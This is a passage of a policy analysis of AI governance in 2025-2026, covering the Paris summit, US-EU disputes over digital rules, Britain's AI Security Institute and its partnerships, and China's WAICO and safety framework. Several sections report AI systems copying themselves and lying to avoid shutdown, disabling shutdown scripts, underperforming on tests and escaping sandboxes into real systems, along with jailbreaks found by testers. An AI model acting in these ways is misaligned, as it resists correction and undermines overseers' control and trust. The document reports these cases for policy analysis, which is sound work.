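Britain explained its decision not to sign the declaration in a letter from the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) to a member of the House of Lords. She wrote that the government agreed with much of the declaration but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and thought the text did not deal with the harder questions about national security. Britain did sign separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity.

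Few observers fully accepted this explanation. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* attributed the refusal partly to strategic alignment with the United States. Downing Street denied that and said the decision was about Britain's national interest, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The BBC also quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who found it hard to identify anything in the text that the government could disagree with.

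Birtwistle was right about what the declaration contains, but the British government objected to what it left out. That objection had merit, because a declaration that omits cyberattacks and weapons avoids the security questions. Britain could still have signed and stated its objection, since it had signed many vague promises at Bletchley. It also had a trade reason to avoid breaking with Washington that week, as Trump had just announced tariffs on steel and aluminium that would affect British exports.

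### Vance's speech

JD Vance, the American vice president, spoke on the second day, on his first foreign trip in office. Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, said that he had come to talk about opportunity and not AI safety. He made four main points:

- American AI should remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States should be the partner that other countries choose.
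- Excessive regulation could kill the industry as it takes off.
- AI should be free of ideological bias, and nobody should turn American systems into tools of censorship.
- AI should make workers more productive instead of replacing them.

He directed his sharpest words at Europe. He said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening the rules on its technology companies. He criticised by name the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how online platforms deal with illegal and harmful content, and its General Data Protection Regulation, which covers personal data. He did not name the AI Act, the only major EU law written to address frontier risks.

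Vance also warned the other guests against partnership with authoritarian governments that subsidise their technology exports, plainly meaning China, which France had spent a year bringing into the summit. He said such a deal would chain a country to a master that wants to seize its information infrastructure.

His argument about large companies deserves more attention than it got. He observed that the businesses most eager for safety rules are often those that already dominate the market, and asked whether such rules protect the public or the companies. The suspicion is reasonable where a rule costs every developer the same amount, because that amount is a far larger share of a start-up's budget than of Google's. It is weaker where a rule applies only to developers who train models above a very high threshold of computing power, since few start-ups would reach it.

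Vance said that not all concerns about safety "go out the window", but he argued that the future would belong to whoever built power plants and chip factories and would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He left before Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave a speech rather close to his in mood. She said that leadership in AI was still up for grabs and announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion, including €50 billion of public money. The German broadcaster DW reported that Macron also wanted less red tape but defended regulation as necessary for trust.

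### The safety researchers' complaint

People who worked on frontier risks found the summit's setting as discouraging as its text. Many companies had met the Seoul deadline for safety frameworks, but CSIS found that none presented its framework on the main stage. RUSI, a British defence institute, describes in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* how participants hastily arranged talks on security threats and safety frameworks in hotels around Paris. The organisers put the first International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley, in a back room. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, complained in *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* that Paris had ignored the thresholds and tests promised in Seoul when it should have built on them.

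The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urged countries not to sign. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He wanted governments to require companies to be open about their safety plans, and to measure dangers such as cyberattacks and help with weapons. Anthropic already had such a plan, so a legal duty would have been little burden to it, which fits the pattern Vance described. But the rivals it would have burdened were mostly other very large companies. Amodei also wanted democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states, which put him closer to Vance than to the French hosts.

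Bouverot replied that France had broadened the conversation without abandoning safety. Before the summit, she said that there was no evidence that AI could escape human control, and that the world had been through "a bit of a science fiction moment" when Britain held its summit. She thought companies had already made plenty of commitments, and that Paris could do more good by making those commitments compatible with each other.

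Others welcomed the change, including the Oxford institute, which thought the earlier focus on existential threats had crowded out human rights, inclusion and the future of work. But the summit produced no firm promises on those subjects, which weakens that defence, and RUSI found the discussion of present harms muted too.

The claim of "no evidence" was too strong even in February 2025. Two months earlier, the testing group Apollo Research had reported that leading models, faced with a fictional threat of shutdown, sometimes tried to copy themselves to another server and then lied about it. The experiment showed some of the behaviour that would make an escape dangerous in a more capable system, though it did not prove that any model could escape, because the scenario was contrived and the copying could not have worked. Bouverot said she wanted to work from scientific consensus, and the panel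 meant to supply it had just published its report.

### What had become of transatlantic coordination

Before 2025, the US and the EU regularly discussed these questions in the Trade and Technology Council, which they set up in June 2021 to repair relations after the trade disputes of Trump's first term. Senior officials met about twice a year, and ten working groups under them dealt with matters such as export controls, supply chains and technical standards.

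Its AI work was careful and mostly technical. In December 2022, the EU and the United States published a joint roadmap for evaluating trustworthy AI, in which they agreed to develop common terms, cooperate on international standards and track emerging risks. They followed it in May 2023 with a list of 65 shared definitions. Shared definitions mattered because the EU was writing a binding law while the United States relied on a voluntary framework for managing risk. If both meant the same thing by "risk" or "robustness", a company could use one set of tests for both the law and the framework.

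In 2023 the council also started work on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, which the G7 took over and published that October. At a meeting in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024, the EU's new AI Office and the American safety institute agreed to open a direct dialogue on testing.

The Leuven meeting was the council's sixth, and no seventh took place in 2025. The council depended only on both sides' willingness to attend, so neither had to break a treaty or repeal a law to stop meeting. Its definitions remained available for anyone to use, but Europe lost a forum where officials could settle disputes over rules before they reached presidents and led to tariffs.

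### European rules as a trade dispute

Ten days after Vance spoke, Trump directed officials in a memorandum to consider tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations that burden American companies. A White House fact sheet named the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits how the largest platforms treat competitors. In April, American diplomats pressed the Commission and several European governments to oppose the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. The Commission still published the code in July.

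That same month the two sides struck a trade deal that capped most American tariffs on European goods at 15%. In a joint statement on 21 August, they agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" but did not define the phrase. The Commission maintained that its digital laws had never been up for negotiation, but on 25 August Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against any country that kept digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. In November, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked relief from steel tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules.

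The pressure grew in December, after the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under the DSA. The US trade representative's office responded by listing European companies that could face fees or restrictions, including Mistral and much larger businesses such as SAP and Siemens. The US government then barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the country.

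It is harder to say whether any of this changed European law. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as systems that screen job applicants. Dozens of European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, had asked in July for a two-year pause, so the Commission was not acting only on American wishes. The duties for general-purpose models, which cover frontier risks, had taken effect in August and stayed in force. Brussels also kept enforcing the law that Vance disliked most, as the fine against X shows.

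### The American safety institute gets a new name

The Trump administration kept its safety institute but changed its purpose. On 3 June 2025, Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saying that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He still wanted it to test models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. The institute was supposed to cooperate with foreign regulators on testing, but Lutnick also gave it the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

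Britain had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name in February, days after the Paris summit, in favour of "security".

The Trump administration was blunter about international bodies. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticized many of them for promoting burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, or for coming under the influence of Chinese companies. In September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A month earlier, the General Assembly had created the scientific panel and the global dialogue that the Paris signatories had endorsed. The panel writes assessments and the dialogue holds meetings, but neither has any power over companies or governments, so Kratsios was rejecting a form of control that the UN had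 not proposed.

### Three separate disputes

Governments had three separate disagreements over AI in 2025 and divided differently on each. People often merge them by describing 2025 as the year when America chose innovation and Europe chose safety.

| Government | How serious are frontier risks? | Who may regulate American companies? | Who should profit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Serious enough to test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Washington, without foreign "screws" | American developers and chipmakers |
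| France | Loss of control is unproven | Europe, with simpler rules | French and European companies, with foreign capital |
| Britain | Security needed more attention than Paris gave it | National law within a broader global approach | British business, with light burdens |
| European Commission | Serious enough for legal duties | Europe, for anyone selling there | European companies, helped by public investment |

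On the first question, France and the United States were closer to each other than either was to the safety researchers. Macron and Vance both wanted to talk about growth, and France had taken loss of control off the agenda before Vance arrived. The two governments disagreed on the second and third questions. France defended Europe's right to make rules and wanted European customers for Mistral, while Vance promised that the most powerful systems would run on chips designed and made in America.

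Companies can also accept rules on safety while opposing other AI rules. When the EU's code of practice opened for signature, Musk's xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but refused the rest, which it considered harmful to innovation. Meta refused the whole code. xAI's choice suggests that the dispute was about more than whether frontier risks are real.

The disputes still affect one another. American objections to the DSA concern speech and market power, and Europe could concede on them without making any AI model more dangerous. But if tariffs can make Brussels drop a law on online content, they can also make it drop a safety test for frontier models, and its threat to close the European market to unsafe systems would lose credibility.

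## 2024 to 2026: Britain's partnerships

Britain can offer expertise in AI safety. Its safety institute, now called the AI Security Institute, tests leading models before their release, and three prime ministers have used that work to claim a place in talks among stronger powers. But Britain cannot bargain with AI companies as the EU does, because its market is much smaller and it has no law on frontier models.

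### What the institute does

The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Its American counterpart gets $10 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. Britain's October 2026 budget added another £120 million, The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In July 2026, the government announced that it would move the institute from the technology department to the prime minister's office, according to Computer Weekly.

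Several of the institute's senior staff came from the companies whose models they now test. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. These backgrounds help the institute win developers' trust, but they also give outsiders a reason to question its independence.

The institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, its director reported in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). Its staff attack a model's safeguards as a criminal might and tell the developer which attacks worked. In work on biological risks with OpenAI and Anthropic, they found dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that defeat a model's refusals across many subjects.

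The tests also help Britain prepare. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, a minister said that the institute had tested two powerful Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government then advised British companies and regulators on how to protect themselves.

Foreign governments use the institute's work too. It provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report and publishes Inspect, a free software tool for testing models. Both give Britain some influence over how other countries measure dangerous capabilities, but not over how they respond to them.

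### The 2024 memorandum and a joint test

On 1 April 2024, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum on AI safety testing. The two countries' AI safety institutes were to align their methods, share information about risks and run at least one joint test on a publicly available model. They also planned to explore staff exchanges. The memorandum is not a treaty, and it gives neither institute a right to see a company's models.

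Its best-known result is a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two institutes tested the model before its release in October 2024, and the AI Security Institute published the results on 19 November. The tests covered biology, cyberattack, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards.

Each institute ran its own tests and shared its findings with the other. Testers asked the model questions and compared its performance with that of earlier models and, in some cases, human experts. They also gave it software tools and set it tasks with many steps, such as breaking into a practice computer system. In biology, it did much better when it could use specialist software. In the cyber and software tasks, it was roughly level with or somewhat ahead of the best earlier models. The most worrying result was that testers routinely got round its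 safeguards with jailbreaks that were already public.

The public learned this four weeks after the model went on sale. The two institutes published a similar evaluation of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, a month before Trump returned to office.

### The Technology Prosperity Deal

Trump and Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor as prime minister, signed the Technology Prosperity Deal during Trump's state visit in September 2025. It covers AI, quantum computing and civil nuclear energy. Under the AI part, the two institutes are to work together on measurement and standards, study the most advanced models and exchange staff. A working group led by ministers was to meet by April 2026, and the governments were to review progress every year, according to *uk us tech prosperity deal*, a briefing from the CBI, the British employers' federation.

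TechInformed reported that the memorandum creates no legal obligations, commits neither government to spend money and lets either side leave by written notice. It also takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade deal. That clause allowed the United States to use cooperation on technology as leverage in unrelated disputes.

Washington paused the deal within three months, in December 2025, because of concerns about British digital regulation and food standards (Free Malaysia Today, *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain*, 2025). BISI's *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal* argues that the pause exposed an unequal dependence, because Britain needed the deal to show that it was still attractive after leaving the EU, while the United States regarded Britain as one partner among many. The deal was still paused in May 2026, after the date set for the working group, when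 the trade minister updated MPs on it (Bryant, *Letter from the Minister of State for Trade*, 2026).

Testing continued despite the pause. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute (2026) published its cyber tests of an early version of Mythos, which was significantly better than earlier models at simulated multi-step attacks. Anthropic gave the institute access to the model, so the tests did not require the suspended deal.

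### What the companies have promised

Three leading developers have agreements with the British government:

- **Anthropic, February 2025:** to explore uses of its Claude models in public services, and to keep working with the institute on capabilities and risks
- **OpenAI, July 2025:** to explore public-service uses and investment in British data centres, and to share more technical information with the institute
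- **Google DeepMind, late 2025:** to share data and publish research with the institute on monitoring a model's written reasoning, on AI's social and emotional effects and on its economic impact

Beaumont writes that the memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere all include commitments to work with the institute, but these do not oblige a company to hand over any particular model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs, warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release or disclosure of incidents. Nor does it guarantee that anyone will act if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees.

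The agreements also mix safety with commerce. The government hopes to buy from these companies and attract their investment while its institute looks for faults in their products. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic would provide up to £200 million in resources for a new national biosecurity laboratory. The government is contributing £100 million. This support could speed up useful work, but it gives ministers another reason to avoid a quarrel with the companies.

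### Other governments

Britain's arrangements with other partners are looser still.

| Partner | Main arrangement | What it asks of the parties |
|---|---|---|
| France | Research partnership with Inria, February 2024 | Joint work between the institute and French computer scientists |
| Canada | AI safety partnership, May 2024 | Share expertise, exchange staff and look for joint research |
| Singapore | Memorandum of cooperation, November 2024 | Share research and information, and work towards common testing standards |
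| Japan | Digital partnership, December 2022 | Regular meetings of ministers, with AI as one subject among many |
| Germany | Friendship treaty, July 2025 | Broad cooperation, including on technology |
| EU | Horizon Europe, which Britain rejoined in January 2024 | Britain pays into the research programme and its scientists can compete for grants |

The German treaty and the Horizon arrangement create legal duties, but none concerns testing frontier models. Most practical cooperation on testing takes place in the Network, where Germany takes part through the EU.

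Burnham says Britain's "decent relations" with China and India help qualify it to lead talks on AI, according to the Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with both the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents.

But none of the company agreements described above covers a Chinese developer. The institute can test a Chinese open-weight model once it is public, but by then nobody can withdraw it.

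### Washington interrupts the testing

In September 2026, Anthropic did not give the institute its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, for testing. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The reason emerged later that month, when Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the American government had tested them, and that a British official had confirmed the request.

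Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quoted an American official as saying that the US government wanted to secure its own systems first and had applied this policy to every new frontier model. But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month. Either the Americans had already finished with Astra, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

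The White House soon reversed its position. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that companies could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that testing had resumed and named Google's Gemini 4 Argon as an example. The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, however, so his example does not confirm that testing of their models has resumed.

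No one broke an agreement. Anthropic's memorandum with Britain was in place throughout, but it made no difference once the White House asked the company to wait.

### Does closeness buy influence or silence?

Supporters of the British approach argue that a government can influence only what it can see. The institute's work on biological risks gave OpenAI and Anthropic a chance to fix weaknesses that criminals might otherwise have found first. Britain's close relationship with the United States may also have helped end the September dispute. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the reversal to lobbying by Narayan. A minister from a less friendly country might have struggled to secure it.

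This influence is limited. Narayan won back the access that Britain had in the summer, and the Americans might have restored it anyway after finishing their own checks. The Lords debate also suggests that companies do not always act on the institute's findings. One peer said that the institute's testers had found ways round the safeguards of Mythos and Fable, including a way to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models regardless. The minister did not dispute this, but replied that the government had advised companies on the risks and that sector regulators were best placed to deal with them.

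Critics say that Britain keeps quiet in return for access. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from January, Narayan (2026) refused to give "a running commentary" when an MP asked which companies had let the institute test their latest models. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to the institute's director, Byrne (2026) complained that MPs had waited almost two months for a reply to their request for a meeting, and were then offered a date when they would be away. Commercial secrecy or disorganisation could explain both episodes, so they are weak evidence of political pressure.

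In LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, explained Britain's absence from a call by more than 20 countries for common safety rules. He said access to American models was partly why the government would want to stay "in lock step with the United States". Britain had also joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration in 2025, but gave its own reasons.

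In December 2026, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, suggested that AI developers must allow independent testing. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, was then asked whether the law should require it. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reported his answer that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it passed such a law. Fear of losing access gives the government a reason not to legislate, whether or not anyone in Washington has made a threat.

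Reynolds's fear is reasonable, because most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction and could delay launching in Britain. But Britain had no testing law in September and still lost access to Mythos 5.1. A law would at least give companies a legal duty to weigh against a request from the White House, though it would work only if they valued British customers enough to comply.

British leaders talk freely about frontier risks but have been much more reluctant to impose duties on American companies. Burnham called for global AI standards at the United Nations a few hours after Trump had rejected them there, and the head of MI6 spoke publicly about potentially catastrophic risks. When Britain dropped "safety" from the institute's name in 2025, the technology secretary, Kyle, still told Parliament in *Letter AI Security Institute* that danger might come from the models themselves and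 not only from people misusing them.

Narayan's longer-term plan is to make Britain harder to ignore. In July 2026, he described a "ladder of strategic leverage" to the Business and Trade Committee's inquiry *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Britain would first secure enough foreign chips, then buy from a wider range of suppliers, and finally build its own technology in chosen fields such as chip design and AI safety. It would not spend heavily on its own frontier language model, so it would depend on American models for years. The plan also assumes that other countries will come to need something Britain makes.

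### Plans for mandatory incident reporting

Narayan set out the government's domestic plans in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). His main legal proposal was to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, so that organisations would identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* noted that many details were still missing.

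Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that incident reporting was only "under consideration". It might apply only to operators of essential services that fall victim to incidents, not to AI developers.

That choice would decide what the government learns. If an AI agent escaped from a developer's test environment and engineers stopped it before it did any damage, no hospital or power company would know, even though such a near miss could warn of loss of control. Even after a real break-in, the victim may not be able to tell that an AI agent was responsible or which company made it. The government could use a rule for developers to find out whether they can control their systems, and a rule for operators to help defend Britain's infrastructure.

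Britain has less reason than usual to fear an American objection here. Three days before Narayan's speech, Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times. If companies must already report to Washington, sending a similar report to London would take little extra work, although the White House might still object to foreign governments receiving sensitive details.

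The October budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents (Professional Security, *Budget comments*, 2026). Developers have no duty to report such incidents, so the unit would learn of many cases only if victims or companies chose to report them. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of mandatory reporting and of legal powers to obtain models or halt their deployment. According to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026), the government still cannot agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should cover.

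### The plan for the G20

Burnham wants to pursue his international ambitions through the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that Britain would act as an "honest broker" and work towards a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI. G20 leaders will meet in Manchester, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026).

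By December, Burnham had described the aims more precisely. He wanted leaders to agree that users should be able to tell when an AI system has gone wrong, and that developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. These disclosure duties would not require a developer to pass a test or stop building anything, which may make them easier for Washington and Beijing to accept.

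The G20 has an advantage over a group of like-minded countries because both the United States and China are members. But it works by consensus, so either can block a text, and its declarations are not legally binding. Trump told the same UN meeting that his country "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI. A broker also needs both sides to trust it. Burnham introduced Britain to the UN as "America's closest ally", which is unlikely to reassure Beijing, and the White House was withholding models from Britain's institute that same month.

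Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) recommends that Britain help other middle powers to coordinate while establishing a leading role for itself in AI security. A group of middle powers could agree on rules without American or Chinese consent, but it would have little direct power over the companies that build frontier models. The two routes are compatible if Britain first gathers support among middle powers and then takes a shared proposal to Manchester, but they conflict if ministers avoid middle-power initiatives to protect Britain's access to American models.

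MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want something firmer than a declaration and have opened an inquiry into how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety and security during its presidency. Narayan has asked the institute to help shape common technical standards. He also suggested that Britain could combine its skills in testing and chip design to develop ways to verify that AI systems comply with rules. The United States and China would need such methods to check compliance with any promise to slow down, but they would first have to agree to let someone use them.

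## 2025 and 2026: China's proposals and its own safety rules

Britain wants to take common AI standards to the G20 in 2027. China made its own bid to shape AI rules at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The conference issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Many delegates came from developing countries, and Li warned them of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

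### The offer to other governments

The non-binding Action Plan has 13 points, most of them about development, such as computing infrastructure, data and help for poorer countries. Its point on safety is that governments should assess risks promptly, agree on a widely recognised safety framework, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. The *Special Edition* newsletter from Concordia AI, a safety research group with offices in Beijing and Singapore, called these proposals detailed but said it was unclear how they would be implemented.

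Xi Jinping promoted WAICO at an Asia-Pacific summit in November 2025, saying that it could set governance rules and make AI a public good, Dawn reported. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where the organisation is based. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

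China has mostly advertised WAICO as help with development. The 2025 offer included training, research partnerships and shared open-source models, and CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, wrote about bridging the digital divide and achieving common prosperity. A government with few engineers could use this help but would learn little from it about whether a frontier model is dangerous.

The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that ten of the founders are African and twelve are Asian. It names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela as founders, and Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) adds Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Cameroon.

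Membership appeals to countries that cannot train frontier models because it offers access to technology and a say in rules that others write. They had few such opportunities before. Kenya, for example, was the only African founder of the Network of safety institutes. Russia and Cuba are under American sanctions, so they risk little by joining a body without the United States. Brazil and Indonesia risk more, and their membership is probably a hedge that lets them accept Chinese help while still buying American technology.

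China also insists that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun on 28 September 2026 whether talks between Washington and Beijing would be enough. Guo repeated China's position on the UN but also supported the bilateral talks.

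WAICO is hard to reconcile with that position because it is outside the UN system. China responds that WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. Developing countries, the main audience for China's offer, form a majority in both WAICO and the UN. Neither venue can restrain American developers, because WAICO does not include the United States and the UN's new AI bodies have no power over companies.

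### What Chinese law requires

Most of China's binding AI rules take effect when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. The main ones are the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that some providers must pass a security assessment and file details with regulators before launch, and that afterwards they must police content, protect users and label AI-generated material. Regulators can also inspect a service's training data and algorithms, Zhao said.

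In 2023, Chinese developers held back chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, finished writing these rules, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Regulators have since extended the approach to other products, including AI companions. The companion regulation requires parental consent for children under 14 and bars virtual partners for all minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

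Chinese law covers models much less before they are offered to the public, although they can already be dangerous by then. Its rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing quoted in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, said the rules depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". The law also has a gap for open-weight models. Zhao notes that publishing a model's weights may not count as providing a public service, although most leading Chinese developers release models this way.

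The Chinese government may know about AI incidents that the public does not. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that a 2025 regulation requires organisations to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but does not require public disclosure. American federal law has no general disclosure requirement either. Colville found no Chinese technical paper that reported an agent escaping a properly secured sandbox, an isolated test environment. Yet CNA reported that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute.

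### Framework 3.0

China addresses frontier risks more directly in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee, TC260, writes under the internet regulator's guidance. The first edition, published in September 2024, said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The second edition, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle. The Carnegie Endowment found that leading technical institutes and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, had contributed to the second edition.

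TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, treats some of these dangers as present. Its preface warns that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people may fail to foresee or control where this leads. Citing industry reports, it describes three kinds of behaviour:

- models that refused to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script
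- models that recognised a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done
- models that escaped a test environment to improve their scores and broke into real external systems

The framework recommends that developers check safety during training, but it is guidance, and no regulator can fine a company for ignoring it. It calls promoting innovation the "first priority" and lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. A Chinese negotiator can therefore cite the framework to raise American chip controls as a safety issue. When China made the same complaint in Geneva in 2024, the Americans treated it as a change of subject.

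Some of this guidance may become law. In May 2026, three Chinese government bodies issued a policy on AI agents in which they named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told CNA that the standard would be the world's first of its kind. The Straits Times reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that officials are also studying broader AI legislation.

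Chinese official opinion on AI safety remains unsettled. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a report by a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over artificial general intelligence as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. An analyst interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that Chinese leaders had put AI safety on the agenda but had not made up their minds about it.

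### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a different kind of oversight for American developers, one that no American law requires. An independent evaluator would work inside the laboratory with an employee's access and follow a model through training. If the model showed specified dangerous capabilities, agreed checkpoints would take effect.

| | China's rules for public services | Framework 3.0 | Amodei's proposal |
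|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding | Guidance | Proposal |
| When checks apply | When a company offers a service to the public | Throughout development and use | Throughout training, with extra steps once dangerous capabilities appear |
| Who checks | Regulators | Mainly the developer | An independent evaluator |
| View of training | Regulators can inspect data and algorithms | Developer should check safety | Continuing access |

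In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped from their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Rules that start to apply only when a service becomes public are poorly suited to an accident inside a developer's own test. An embedded evaluator might have noticed the weakness in the sandbox beforehand, though OpenAI's staff had the same opportunity and missed it.

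China has not adopted the idea, and its regulators may see little need for it because they can already demand information from companies. But a regulator who inspects a service before launch sees much less of its development than someone who works alongside the engineers. An evaluator would also have to be independent of both the company and officials who want the industry to grow, which would be hard to arrange in China. The United States would face a similar problem if companies chose and paid their own evaluators.

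### What Concordia's figures show

Concordia AI found in its 2026 report on AI safety in China that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. But it also found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results alongside any release in the past year, according to The Korea Times.

The first figure depends on which papers Concordia considers relevant. An earlier edition, Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), covered technical work on subjects such as making models forget dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for power-seeking. It found nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months. Both editions are evidence of a growing research community, but a count of papers cannot measure the quality of the work or show whether developers use it. Growth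 in the count also does not mean that safety is a rising share of Chinese AI research, because the share would be unchanged if all AI papers had also increased by 60%.

The second figure is lenient, since it would count a developer that released twenty models and published one test result. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a stricter count by the research firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found specific safety results tied to a named model for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine of those 31 had results available by launch.

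The two counts are compatible, because Concordia counts companies over one year and SemiAnalysis counts releases over almost six. SemiAnalysis also includes models from before such reports were common, which lowers its percentage. It gave no matching figure for American companies, so its count does not show how large the gap between the two countries is. Both count only what companies publish, and a company may run tests that it never publishes. But SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers together, which leaves foreign governments with little evidence for judging China's precautions.

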